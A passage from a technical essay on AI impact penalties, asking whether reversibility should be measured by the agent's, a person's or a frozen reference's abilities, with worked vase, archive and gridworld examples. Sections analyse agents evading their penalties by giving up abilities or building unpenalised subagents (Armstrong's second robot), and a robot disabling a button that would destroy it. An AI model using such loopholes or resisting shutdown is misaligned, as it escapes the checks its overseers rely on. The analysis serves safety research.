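| Infinite (a glued vase is a different thing) | 0.44 | 0.44 |

As the distance grows, the menders' advantage shrinks and eventually disappears. A stricter standard therefore makes the penalty depend less on the agent's ability to mend, but it does so by not counting repairs that people may be quite happy with.

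People can disagree about whether a replica is closer to the original vase than a glued vase is. If the distance measures appearance, a perfect replica is at distance 0 and a glued vase with visible seams might be at 0.5. If the distance measures whether it is the vase that the owner's grandmother bought, the replica is infinitely far away, and the glued vase can stay at 0.5. Without discounting, a robot that can buy replicas but can't use glue incurs an unreachability penalty of 0 under the first distance and 1 under the second. A robot that can use glue but can't buy replicas incurs 0.39 under both. So the robot that can buy replicas counts as better at undoing a break for a florist, but the robot that can use glue counts as better for the owner's family.

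The learned measures also contain a choice of this kind, although it isn't written down as a distance. If the network that orders observations can detect the seams in a glued vase, it can place the glued vase after the unbroken one, and mending will never make the break look fully reversible. Other details can also reveal the order. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the state, $h$ rose with the clock throughout the run. The jumps for broken vases mostly remained visible, but an agent penalized for every rise in $h$ would incur a small penalty just because time passed.

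## Can an agent lower its penalty by changing its own abilities?

An agent can lower its penalty by changing its own abilities, because the penalty is calculated from them. It can learn to repair things before it breaks them, give up an ability that raises the penalty for the loss, or build a second robot whose abilities the penalty doesn't cover. Stuart Armstrong worked out the second-robot case in a series of posts in 2020. The vase calculations in this section are derivations and, unless stated otherwise, use a discount of 0.99, a penalty weight of 3, the stepwise baseline and a detour that loses the agent 2 points.

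### Learning to repair first

If the robot learns to mend the vase in two steps before touching it, its penalty for breaking the vase falls from 0.794 to 0.016. With a weight of 3, the penalty is only about 0.05 points, so the robot walks through the vase instead of taking the detour.

Learning to mend the vase incurs no penalty, because the actual state and the baseline state are still the same. Comparing reachability before and after the robot learns wouldn't produce a penalty either. The new skill raises reachability only from the state where the vase is broken. While the vase is intact, every other state is exactly as reachable as before, so counting gains as well as losses makes no difference.

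For a single vase, the robot would give up as much as 1.95 points of task reward to learn this skill. The skill lasts, so if the robot has ten jobs ahead, each in a different room with a vase in the way, learning it is worth 19.5 points. The owner may end up with ten broken vases, because the stepwise baseline gives the robot no reason to mend any of them.

An agent can learn in order to lower its penalty only if it foresees that learning will lower it. An agent that plans with a fixed copy of its present reachability function would expect no such benefit. But the penalty can also fall without the agent planning it, for example when the slow mender learns to mend through random exploration.

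### When the repair kit is part of the state

Unlike a skill, a repair kit is an object that a designer can easily include in the state. Suppose a visitor offers the robot a kit that lets it mend a vase in two steps. If the robot declines, it is never offered the kit again. If it accepts, it can later throw the kit away in one step. There are now ten states, because the vase can be in any of its five conditions whether or not the robot has the kit.

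| What the robot does | Penalty, losses only | Penalty, losses and gains |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the kit | 0.005 | 0.501 |
| Then breaks the vase | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Declines the kit and breaks the vase | 0.397 | 0.398 |

The last row is about half of 0.794 because the average runs over ten states instead of five. A designer would have to double the weight to 6 to get the same effect as before. At that weight, if only losses count, the robot accepts the kit and walks through the vase for a total penalty of 0.12 points. If gains count too, the total penalty for accepting the kit and breaking the vase is about 3.1 points, so the robot declines the kit and takes the detour.

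Counting gains therefore works here, but the penalty of 0.501 applies regardless of why the robot takes the kit, so it would also discourage a robot from taking the kit to mend a vase that someone else had broken.

Preparing in this way lowers the penalty only because the visitor offers the kit just once. Suppose instead that the kit is always in a cupboard, and that fetching it and putting it back take ten steps each. Breaking the vase then incurs a penalty of about 0.09 under either way of counting, even if the robot has never opened the cupboard. Reachability assumes the best available plan, which is to fetch the kit, mend the vase and put the kit back, so the robot doesn't have to prepare. The same would be true of skills if the designer included the robot's training in the state and lessons were always available.

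### Giving up an ability

A robot can also lower its relative reachability penalty by reducing its own abilities. The bumper's penalty for breaking the vase is only 0.2, because the bumper can do little with an intact vase. If the carrier deletes its carrying software and then walks through the vase, it loses 0.6 points instead of 2.38. The deletion incurs no penalty if the state description leaves out the robot's software.

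If the agent needs a detachable arm to carry things and the arm is part of the state, the agent can't lower its penalty by removing the arm before breaking the vase. Permanently removing the arm incurs a penalty of about 0.79, the same as breaking the vase with the arm on, and breaking the vase afterwards adds another 0.1.

### Armstrong's second robot

In Armstrong's gridworld with the red button, the agent earns 1 point the first time any robot gets onto a blue button in the east, multiplied by a discount $\gamma$ for each turn it takes. The penalty depends on the agent's ability to get the red button pressed. The agent starts eight turns away from the red button, so this ability is initially worth $\gamma^8$. Nothing in this world moves by itself, so under the initial inaction baseline the penalty always compares the agent's ability with $\gamma^8$.

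Suppose that the penalty counts only gains in ability and has a large weight. The straight corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, and on any square less than eight steps from the red button the agent's ability would exceed $\gamma^8$. So the agent takes a winding corridor instead, which needs 28 turns. It has a better option, however, because the parts of a second robot are lying next to it:

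1. The agent assembles the second robot without its legs, so that it can't go anywhere yet.
2. It programs the robot to go to the blue button and makes the program permanent.
3. It attaches the legs and stays where it is.
4. The second robot walks down the straight corridor and reaches the blue button in nine turns.

On its way, the second robot stands beside the red button and could press it in one move if its program were different. But the agent is eight turns away and can't change the program, so its own measured ability is still $\gamma^8$ and the penalty is zero. The task is worth more with the second robot if building it takes fewer than 19 turns. For example, with a discount of 0.99 and five turns of building, the task is worth 0.87 points instead of 0.75.

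The agent gains this advantage by giving up control of the second robot. If the robot obeyed a shout of "go south!", the agent could get the red button pressed almost at once, and its measured ability would rise.

The second robot is not completely free either. If the only short route led over the red button, the agent could get the button pressed by waiting, so the agent's measured ability would rise as the robot approached. The robot would have to take a longer route, so the rule against being able to press the button would in effect become a rule against pressing it.

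Armstrong's *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020) describes a gridworld where glowing squares along a corridor permanently give any robot that steps on them the power to teleport, which represents becoming very powerful. The red button can only be reached by teleporting. An agent penalized heavily for changes in ability zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest glowing square. If it can build a second robot, that robot goes straight to a glowing square and teleports to the blue button, while the agent's penalty stays at zero.

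Armstrong concluded that the second robot is only a vivid example of a general problem. Since the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, the agent can evade it by restricting its own future actions. In the world with the red button, the agent could make itself unable to turn while walking, then walk straight past the button without ever being able to step on it. Turner described a similar case, in which a machine watches the agent and holds it back whenever it starts to pursue the auxiliary goal. The agent could then gain a great deal of power without any change in the penalty. The carrier that deletes its carrying software also lowers its penalty by restricting what it can do.

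The designer could try to fix this by adding the second robot's abilities to the calculation, but would then have to define what counts as a robot. Armstrong pointed out that a boulder rolling down the corridor would do the same job as the second robot. Asking what the boulder could achieve if it chose to turn south makes no sense, but a robot with a fixed program is no more able to choose to turn than the boulder is.

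### Penalties on lost ability

Standard relative reachability penalizes losses, and Armstrong found that the initial inaction baseline makes such a penalty much harder to evade. He changed the gridworld so that the agent starts 15 turns from the red button and the second robot has no legs. To make the robot walk, the agent has to give up its own legs to it. The agent can then no longer reach the red button, so its ability to do so drops from $\gamma^{15}$ to 0 and it incurs a penalty.

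Programming the second robot to press the red button for the agent doesn't solve the problem. The auxiliary reward is available only once, so the agent's ability to earn it is permanently 0 after the button is pressed.

The general argument is short. Let $V^{\text{agent}}$ be the best that the agent could do for some auxiliary goal, given how it has programmed the second robot, and let $V^{\text{both}}$ be the best that the two could do if both pursued that goal. The pair could always do what the program already makes them do, so $V^{\text{both}}$ is at least as large as $V^{\text{agent}}$. It follows that

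$$\max\bigl(V(s'_t)-V^{\text{both}}(s_t),\,0\bigr)\;\le\;\max\bigl(V(s'_t)-V^{\text{agent}}(s_t),\,0\bigr)$$

A penalty that limits the agent's losses therefore also limits the pair's losses. The inequality is reversed for gains, so the pair can gain far more ability than the agent's penalty measures.

An obedient helper can keep the agent's measured ability high. If the second robot takes the agent's legs but stays close enough and will go to the red button when told, the agent can still get the button pressed. It therefore incurs no penalty for losing its legs, even though it never gives the order. A penalty that counts both losses and gains requires more precise control. If the agent started eight turns away, the helper would have to be ready to obey but always take exactly eight turns to arrive.

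In Armstrong's view, this doesn't defeat a penalty on losses, because the agent and its helper keep the ability. But keeping the ability does little for the owner of a vase. Suppose the carrier builds an obedient helper that can mend a vase in two steps, and that giving the order takes one step. The carrier's penalty for breaking the vase falls from 0.794 to 0.024, and the carrier has no more reason to order a repair than the fast mender has to make one. Armstrong's result guarantees that the two robots together could undo the damage, but not that they will.

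His overall results for the two main penalties are as follows. In the column for the stepwise baseline, the agent doesn't look ahead.

| Penalty | Can the agent build the second robot? | Does this defeat the penalty under the initial baseline? | And under the stepwise baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Mostly | Yes |

Armstrong noted that the difference between the two rows depends on whether gains or losses count, rather than on whether the penalty measures reachability or reward. He also thought the result was a bigger problem for attainable utility, because that penalty was meant to limit the agent's power, whereas relative reachability was meant to keep states reachable.

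The "No" for relative reachability also holds only if the state includes whatever the agent gives up, as it includes the legs in Armstrong's gridworld. If the state description leaves out something the agent can give up, such as the carrier's software, a penalty on losses fails too.

### The stepwise baseline

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent can avoid a penalty for the second robot's actions by finishing the robot and then doing nothing. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* explains that if the agent's last action was to do nothing, the actual state and the baseline state are identical, so the penalty is zero whatever the second robot does. For example, if the carrier builds a robot that will smash the vase two steps later, and then does nothing, it incurs no penalty when the vase breaks.

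The building phase could still incur a penalty, but Armstrong showed how to avoid that in the gridworld. The agent programs the second robot to do nothing for its first two turns and then whatever the agent wants. The agent's ability is measured as if it would head straight for the red button, and a robot that stands still for two turns can't get there before the agent or block its way. The agent's measured ability is therefore the same before and after it attaches the legs.

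Krakovna and colleagues partly address this problem by simulating further inaction with the stepwise baseline. In one simulation the new robot smashes the vase, and in the other there is no new robot and the vase stays whole. If we leave the robot out of the state description and use a discount of 0.99 for later steps, the carrier incurs a penalty of about 0.78 when it switches the robot on, which is almost the full penalty for breaking the vase.

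In the comments on Armstrong's post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, one reader defended attainable utility by arguing that the simulations would penalize the agent for creating any robot that went on to achieve an auxiliary goal. The designer could choose goals that such a robot was bound to achieve, such as reaching any state other than the one before the robot existed. Armstrong replied that this would require a general definition of a subagent, which he thought was impossible. The reader answered that the designer would only have to recognize the starting state.

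Armstrong's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the penalty for building the robot must be larger than the penalty for the safe ways of doing the task. Designers choose a weight at which the agent does something useful, and at that weight building a robot might incur a smaller penalty than any safe action. The reader agreed that this was the right comparison and gave a reason why an agent might prefer to build the robot. In the example of the car on a winding road, a stepwise penalty with simulations can penalize the agent every time it turns the wheel to avoid a crash, but an agent that hands the wheel to a second robot incurs a penalty only once.

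The two later agreed that, with these simulations, building a second robot effectively replaces the stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline that starts when the robot is built. Relative reachability should then work about as well as it does under the initial baseline, but a penalty on gains remains weak.

### Do these tricks work outside a gridworld?

In the comments on the teleporter example, Turner called this problem the main open challenge in measuring impact. He then proposed using the agent's own task as the only auxiliary goal. A second robot that kept the agent's measured ability low would also keep its ability to do its task low, so the agent would seem to have no reason to build one.

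Armstrong found a way round this as well. The agent could program the second robot so that, at every turn during construction, continuing and pausing lead to the same expected task reward. The robot would waste one turn before starting work if it was finished on time, and would start at once if it was finished a turn late. Turner accepted that his other improvements had not fixed this problem, which suggested that it was harder than the ones they had fixed, but he doubted that it would prove fatal.

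His proposal has a different drawback. A commenter objected that it can't prevent side effects, even in principle. If the only ability that counts is the ability to do the task, a vase that has no bearing on the task isn't part of the calculation.

Armstrong's general proof for attainable utility rests on the strong assumptions that the agent builds the second robot in a single action, and that the robot can tell which policy the agent is following and can help or hinder the agent by exactly the right amount, for instance by taking itself apart. He acknowledged that building the robot step by step was the part of his argument most open to criticism, since with many auxiliary goals, each step has to leave many abilities unchanged. He answered that a very capable agent would also have many more ways to do this, and that it only has to make the penalty smaller than those of the alternatives,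 not bring it to zero.

Turner had argued the opposite in an earlier exchange. A commenter imagined an agent building a superintelligent helper that would make only as many paperclips on request as the agent could have made alone, so the agent's measured ability would stay the same. Turner replied that building anything that powerful would raise the agent's ability to pursue most goals at many points during construction, for example because the agent could redesign the half-finished helper.

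Neither side has experimental evidence. Armstrong worked out his examples by hand, and the published gridworld tests of relative reachability and attainable utility gave the agents nothing to build with. The question still affects current designs. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses an extension of attainable utility as one of five separate components of an agent meant to accept correction and shutdown. The other components include deference to people and keeping the off-switch accessible, so the design doesn't rely on the penalty alone.

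The argument about second robots also depends on the agent deliberately planning to get the most reward. Turner has since added a warning to his proposal that it is a misconception to think reward functions specify an agent's goals. If he is right, a trained agent may never look for such a loophole, but its penalty would still fall whenever it learned to repair something.

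## Should reversibility be judged by what humans can undo?

Judging reversibility by what people can undo would stop a robot's penalty from shrinking as the robot gets better at repairs. The penalty would then depend on which people the designer has in mind and how much help they have. The formula itself changes very little. If $\Pi_H$ is the set of policies that a person could follow, the person's reachability is

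$$R_H(x;y)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi_H}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

and the human-relative version of the relative reachability penalty is

$$d_H(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\bigl(R_H(s'_t;s)-R_H(s_t;s),\,0\bigr)$$

Here the person has to act without the robot, because otherwise the penalty would again depend on the robot's skill. If the owner could order the fast mender to mend the vase, and giving the order took one step, the penalty for breaking the vase would be only 0.024.

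Heitzig and Potham (2026) make the same criticism of the existing penalties in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They write that reachability and attainable utility measure what an agent's actions rule out "from the agent's perspective rather than measuring human capability".

The numerical examples in this section with vases, clay, archives and buildings are derivations. Unless stated otherwise, the vase examples use a discount of 0.99, a penalty weight of 3, the stepwise baseline and a detour that loses the robot 2 points.

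### The vase and its owner

Suppose the penalty depends on what the vase's owner can undo, and the owner can carry a vase but can't mend one. Breaking the vase then incurs a penalty of 0.794, whichever robot does it. With a weight of 3, this is 2.38 points, so all four robots take the detour, and an update that teaches a robot to mend vases doesn't change this. The omelette problem also goes away. As long as the owner can't unbreak eggs, any weight between about 2.5 and 60 leads every robot, including the fast mender, to make the omelette and go round the vase. A robot also gains nothing by learning to mend before it breaks something, or by deleting its carrying software.

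The agent's knowledge still matters, because the agent has to predict what will happen to the vase before it can work out what the owner could do about it.

The main argument for judging reversibility by what humans can undo is that people have to live with the result. They may have to repair it after they have sold the robot or switched it off, when the robot's skill at mending can't help them. This version of the penalty also protects options that only people have. For example, a potter could turn a lump of clay into a bowl, but the robot could not. If the three states are a lump, a bowl, and no clay, then without discounting, destroying the clay incurs a penalty of 1/3 when the calculation uses the robot's abilities and 2/3 when it uses the potter's.

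Some researchers already have this intuition. The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* calls breaking a vase irreversible "regardless of the agent's skills". This conflicts with the survey's own definition of reversibility, under which a robot good enough at mending would make the break reversible. Using $d_H$ instead makes the robot's skill irrelevant.

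But the owner's skill now has the effect that the robot's skill had before. If the owner restores pottery and can mend a vase in ten steps, the penalty for breaking it is only 0.076, so the robot walks through. Even if the owner needs 100 steps, the penalty is only 0.50, or 1.51 points, which is less than the 2 points the robot would lose on the detour. In both cases the robot breaks the vase and leaves the owner to repair it. The penalty depends on how long the repair would take, but not on who has to do it or whether they had other plans.

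### Which people, and with what help?

"What people can do" has at least four meanings, and they lead to very different penalties.

The formula above assumes that one person follows the best possible plan, whether or not anyone could find it, so it can count lost information as recoverable. Suppose a text has been lost for good and nobody remembers it. One of the policies in $\Pi_H$ is to type exactly the missing characters. No real person could choose that policy except by luck, but the maximum includes it, so the undiscounted reachability of the text is 1. Discounting hides the problem for long texts, since a million keystrokes bring reachability to practically zero, but not for a short password.

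A designer could instead use people as they really act. This replaces the maximum with a model of what people would do if they wanted a particular state:

$$R_B(x;y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_{h(y)}(x;y)}\right]$$

where $h(y)$ is the behaviour of a person who wants $y$, including mistakes and giving up. Heitzig and Potham use almost the same quantity as the basis of their measure of human power, except that the robot's own behaviour also affects the result.

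Allowing for human error can change what a robot should do. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to do one of two irreversible things and picks the wrong one 10 per cent of the time. With a discount of 0.99, the robot does best by asking for confirmation once. Putting these numbers into their formula shows that the confirmation raises the person's discounted chance of getting the right result from 0.89 to 0.96. If the robot assumed that people act perfectly, it would have no reason to ask.

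The third possibility is to define reversibility by what people can undo with the help of AI tools. This is probably the most realistic description of how people will repair things, but it brings back part of the original problem, because as the tools improve, $R_H$ rises and the penalty falls for damage that people can repair with them. The designer also has to judge whether those tools will still be available and affordable when something breaks.

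Finally, the standard could be what a whole society could undo given time. Societies can rebuild bridges and retrain specialists, so far more things count as reversible under this standard than under the other three.

Two examples show how much the choice matters. In the first, an agent deletes a town's digitized records, but the paper originals survive. One person could scan them again in 200 weeks, or in 20 weeks with AI tools, and a large team could do it in four. In reality, there is only one archivist, who has a one-in-four chance of finishing. In the second, an agent demolishes a building. One person can't rebuild it, even with AI tools, which can redraw the plans but can't lay bricks. A construction industry could build a replica in two years, but the townspeople have only a one-in-four chance of raising the money. Let one step be a week, and suppose a replica counts as the same building.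 The unreachability penalties are then as follows.

| Whose ability | Archive | Archive, no discount | Building | Building, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person acting perfectly | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People as they would really act | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| One person with AI tools | 0.18 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A society given time | 0.04 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |

With discounting, deleting the archive incurs a larger penalty than demolishing the building only if we judge reversibility by what people would actually do. If we assume they have AI tools, deleting the archive incurs almost no penalty. If we judge by what society could undo, without discounting, neither act is penalized, even though the town might go without the building for two years or permanently.

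Of the four options, judging reversibility by what people would actually do seems best for deciding what a particular town stands to lose. It is also the hardest to calculate, because the designer needs to know how archivists would respond to a job that requires four years of scanning.

### Penalties based on what others can do

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, came close to this penalty from another direction. They pointed out that in Krakovna's future-task method, the value functions are limited to what the agent itself could achieve, whereas theirs may belong to "different agents with different abilities". In their basic set-up, one agent finishes its task and others then act in the same place. The first agent receives an extra reward that depends on the state $s_T$ in which it stops. One version, leaving out the ordinary discount, is

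$$\alpha\sum_{V}P(V)\,\min\bigl(V(s_T),\,V(s_0)\bigr)$$

Each $V$ is a value function that somebody else might have, $P(V)$ is its probability, $s_0$ is the starting state, and $\alpha$ is a weight called a "caring coefficient". Because of the minimum, the agent loses reward if it leaves others worse off than at the start but gains nothing by leaving them better off.

The human-relative penalty is a special case of this formula. If each $V$ is a person's reachability of one state, $R_H(\,\cdot\,;g)$, and all the states $g$ are equally likely, the extra reward is a constant minus $\alpha\,d_H(s_T;s_0)$, because $\min(a,b)=b-\max(b-a,0)$. The agent receives this penalty once, at the end, with the starting state as the baseline. That baseline would again give the agent a reason to take the sushi off the belt. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues left other baselines to future work.

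One of their experiments isolates the difference between the agent's abilities and other people's. An agent has to use a key to collect a parcel from a mail room and then leave the key in one of two rooms or a common area. Five others will need the key later. The agent can go anywhere, but only two of the others can enter the first room and only four can enter the second. All five can use the common area. The agent loses a point for each step, and the extra reward depends on how many of the others could get the key.

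| Weight on the others | Where the agent leaves the key | Others who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First room (nearest) | 40% |
| 5 | Second room | 80% |
| 25 | Common area (far away) | 100% |

A penalty based on the agent's own reachability would not protect the three who can't enter the first room, because the agent can fetch the key from there itself.

In another of their gridworlds, two agents each have to make a box, and they share one key. If the first agent leaves with the key, the second can't finish and ends up with −123 points. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second agent's to −33. The first agent therefore returns the key if its weight on the other's reward is above 1/90, or about 0.011. If the weight is above 1, it lets the other agent use the key first.

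These worlds are small, and the other agents follow fixed policies. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they haven't addressed how to obtain a realistic set of value functions for other people. They also note that people's rewards may be on very different scales, and that an agent may avoid ever finishing its task if it would then be penalized for the harm it has done.

An agent could instead imagine itself in the other person's place, which might seem easier. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) does this by using the kinds of reward the agent receives to estimate how others are doing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with an agent that can free people trapped in large water vats. The agent can get trapped in a vat itself, and it uses that experience to judge others' situations.

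This works for being stuck in a vat, which is much the same for everyone, but it works less well for mending. If an agent that mends quickly imagined itself in the owner's place, it would conclude that the vase takes two steps to mend, and the penalty would again be 0.016. To avoid this, the agent has to imagine having the owner's abilities as well as being in the owner's position.

### What people cannot use

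The most serious objection to the human-relative penalty is that it gives little protection to things people can't use. Suppose the vase is too heavy for its owner to move, so the owner can only look at it where it stands. Breaking it then incurs a penalty of 0.2, or 0.60 points, so every robot walks through it.

In the extreme case, a person can't change anything and can reach only the state they are in. Any difference from the baseline state then makes exactly one state unreachable, so the penalty is $1/|S|$ whether the robot moves a chair or demolishes a hospital. That is 0.2 in the vase example, which has five states, but practically zero in a large world. Somebody who is bedridden or very young, and so depends most on the robot's care, would get the least protection.

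Even things that people can use lose protection if the world also contains many that they can't. Suppose the owner can carry the vase, but the state description also includes 20 valves in a nearby factory, each open or closed, which the owner can't operate. The world then has $5\times2^{20}$ states, about 5.2 million. Without discounting, breaking the vase makes only four of them unreachable for the owner, so the penalty falls from 0.8 to less than one millionth. The designer would need a weight of about 2.6 million to make the robot go around the vase. A robot that could operate the valves would still get a penalty of 0.8 if reachability were judged by its own abilities, because it would lose access to the intact vase in every combination of valve positions.

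One fix is to divide by the number of states the person could reach from the baseline state instead of by the total number of states. The owner's penalty then returns to 0.8 with or without the valves. But for the person who can't change anything, the penalty rises to 1 for any change the robot makes, which would strongly discourage it from even moving a chair.

Heitzig and Potham avoid the valve problem differently, by measuring a person's power in bits. A person who could attain $k$ different goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, and goals the person can't attain have no effect on it. With almost no discounting and one goal per state, breaking the vase reduces the carrying owner's power from $\log_2 5\approx2.32$ bits to 0, however many valves there are. An owner who can't carry the vase but could break it loses 1 bit. But a person who can't change anything has 0 bits before and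 after, so loses nothing on this measure.

People may also learn to use things later. An agent might destroy clay tablets in a script that nobody can read yet. A penalty based on people's present abilities would cover the loss of the tablets as objects, but not of what scholars might one day have read on them. A penalty based on what a society could do given time would cover that too, but it would also treat the loss of anything that society could eventually rebuild as reversible.

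A designer can't combine the advantages of a strong and a weak reference by using the strong one for what people could do in the baseline state and the weak one for what they could do afterwards. If the strong reference can carry the vase and the weak one can't, the robot incurs a penalty of 0.594 for doing nothing, because the two references differ. Subtracting 0.594 to correct this reduces the penalty for breaking the vase from 0.794 to 0.2, the same as with the weak reference alone.

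Judging reversibility by what humans can do also doesn't capture what they value. An owner can carry a jam jar as easily as an heirloom, so $d_H$ protects both equally. Krakovna said on AXRP that a useful measure of impact probably has to account for human values. She suggested giving more weight to the states that matter to people, which would also work with $R_H$.

### Rewarding people for having more options

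Most of the related work rewards agents for giving people new options, in addition to or instead of penalizing them for taking options away. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show how this changes behaviour with an example in which several agents want to play with a doll. If the acting agent's reward counts others' gains as well as their losses, it puts the doll near most of them. If only losses count, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of them.

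*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) is an early example of rewarding gains. It gave assistants a bonus for human "empowerment", roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states that a person's actions could bring about. In a gridworld, a simulated person had blocks on all four sides that were too heavy for them to move. An assistant with the bonus moved the blocks so that the person reached their goal in every trial. An assistant that tried to guess the goal, with every square as a candidate, failed in half the trials, sometimes because it had put a block on the goal. When there were only two candidates and one was right, the guessing assistant always succeeded, in an average of 2.6 steps compared with 4.8 for the assistant with the bonus.

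They also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site, with an AI copilot that could override the controls. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time when the copilot had the bonus and 17 per cent when it didn't. To make the calculation fast enough, the researchers replaced empowerment with the spread of final positions after ten random sequences of actions, so the bonus didn't reflect how well people could steer the lander.

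When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, protecting the pilot's options at the expense of letting the pilot use them. Krakovna raised the related worry that an agent without a suitable baseline may try to take control of its environment to stop people from eliminating options. An inaction baseline guards against this under the human-relative penalty too, as it does in the sushi example.

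In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested an earlier version of their measure in a gridworld with one simulated person behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go and was rewarded only for increasing the person's power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. A penalty on lost options would give the robot no reason to do any of this, because the door is locked in the baseline state too.

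The experiments by Tong and colleagues show the same limit. In one of their worlds, a person is trapped in a vat away from the agent's route. Agents with a side-effect penalty but no empathy reward left all the vats intact and rescued nobody. Agents with both the penalty and the reward rescued the person 99.8 per cent of the time.

A drawback of rewarding gains is that they can make up for losses. Suppose a robot unlocks a storeroom that the owner can arrange in any of eight ways. If this choice is independent of everything else, it adds 3 bits to the owner's power, more than the 2.32 bits lost by breaking the vase. A robot that had to break the vase to unlock the storeroom would have a reason to do both. The human-relative penalty doesn't let gains offset losses, since it counts each lost state separately and ignores gains.

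The exchange can also be between people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant can take control away from a bystander while helping its user. In its illustration, the bystander's actions lead to different outcomes without the assistant's help, but all lead to the same outcome with it. The paper measures harm as the drop in the bystander's empowerment. Heitzig and Potham limit such exchanges by giving more weight to people with little power. At one setting of their measure, reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any increase in power for another person who started with 1 bit.

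| Method | If others lose options | If others gain options | Abilities used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, with the minimum | Less reward | No effect | Other agents' |
| Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, without it | Less reward | More reward | Other agents' |
| Du and colleagues | Less reward | More reward | The person's, estimated from sampled actions |
| Heitzig and Potham | Less reward | More reward | Those of imperfect people, with the robot's help |
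| Tong and colleagues | Less reward | More reward | The agent's own, in the other's position |

Heitzig and Potham mention that a designer could instead use their measure as a constraint, requiring that human power not fall. They warn that there may be no policy that satisfies it. The constraint would also apply to total human power, so a robot could still break a vase and make up for it by unlocking a storeroom.

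### When the agent changes what people can do

An agent can test its own ability to mend a vase by trying, but it has to rely on observation or a model to judge the owner's ability. If the model wrongly predicts that the owner can mend a vase in two steps, the penalty falls from 0.794 to 0.016, and the robot breaks the vase. The robot may never discover the mistake, since the owner is the one who fails to mend the vase. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" about human behaviour, in which training leads the agent to a model that is convenient but inaccurate.

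People's abilities also change, and the agent can change them. If the robot teaches the owner to mend a vase in two steps, the penalty for breaking one drops to 0.016. The robot therefore gains as much from teaching the owner as it would have gained from learning the skill under the original penalty. As with the repair kit, the lesson may incur a penalty if the owner's skill is part of the state and the penalty counts gains as well as losses.

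A robot that teaches its owner to mend vases is less worrying than one that learns to mend them itself, because the owner keeps the skill after the robot has gone and can use it on vases the cat breaks. But the robot still has a reason to teach people to clean up after it, and the owner has less say in whether the vase should break.

The opposite change is more dangerous. If the robot does all the carrying for years, the owner may lose the strength or the habit. The designer's estimate of the owner's abilities then falls, which lowers the penalty for breaking the vase from 0.794 to 0.2. If the owner's ability is part of the state and can't be regained, losing it incurs a penalty of about 0.79, just as removing the carrier's detachable arm did. But people lose skills slowly, and partly by their own choice. A stepwise comparison that extends only a few steps ahead would miss the loss. The initial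 inaction baseline would include it if the agent could predict how the owner would have lived without a robot.

If the penalty is based on how people really act, it also depends on what they believe. Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot might sometimes give people false beliefs about what others will do, if this would help them coordinate better and attain more of their goals. They suggest adding a term to the robot's reward to discourage this.

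Another problem arises because Heitzig and Potham count the robot's help as part of what people can do. The more people depend on the robot, the more power they would lose without it. In their analysis, the robot would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, since its destruction would permanently reduce people's power. The human-relative penalty doesn't create this incentive if it treats the robot as absent from the start, because destroying the robot then removes nothing the penalty counted. The robot may still have a reason to avoid destruction in order to finish its task.

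Heitzig and Potham suggest reducing dependence by making the robot assume a small probability that it will start to act at random or even against people's interests. A simplified version for the vase assumes that the robot may fail permanently at each step. If the owner can order a repair from the fast mender, a 5 per cent chance of failure per step raises the penalty for breaking the vase from 0.024 to about 0.13, still far below 0.794. To make the robot go round the vase at a weight of 3, the designer would have to assume about a 45 per cent chance of failure per step, which is close to assuming that the owner will have no robot at all.

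## Can the yardstick be a fixed model or a fixed set of abilities?

A fixed set of reference abilities keeps the penalty from shrinking as the agent improves, but it also preserves any gaps in ability or knowledge that the reference had when the designer chose it. Unlike the owner's abilities, the reference doesn't change when the robot teaches the owner to mend vases or when the owner gets out of the habit of carrying things. A designer could freeze a list of actions or an earlier version of the agent, or use a deliberately coarse model of the world. The designer could also measure how far the actual state is from the baseline state, without considering what anyone could undo.

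This section's calculations with vases, doors, storms and other household examples are derivations. Unless stated otherwise, they use a discount of 0.99, a penalty weight of 3, the stepwise baseline and a detour that loses the robot 2 points.

### Freezing the actions or the whole agent

Let $\theta_0$ stand for the frozen reference, including its actions, its model of their effects, its planning and its discount. The penalty is then

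$$d_0(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\bigl(R_{\theta_0}(s'_t;s)-R_{\theta_0}(s_t;s),\,0\bigr)$$

If the reference is the carrier, the results are the same as with an owner who can carry a vase but not mend it. Every robot gets a penalty of 0.794 for breaking the vase and goes around it, whatever skills the robot later gains or deletes.

Freezing only the list of actions isn't enough, because the robot's skill is part of the transition model. In the earlier gluing example, a better gripper that raised the chance of success from one in a hundred to certainty would cut the unreachability penalty from 0.50 to 0.01, even though the list of actions stayed the same. The designer therefore also has to freeze the model of what the actions do, which in practice probably means keeping a copy of an earlier agent.

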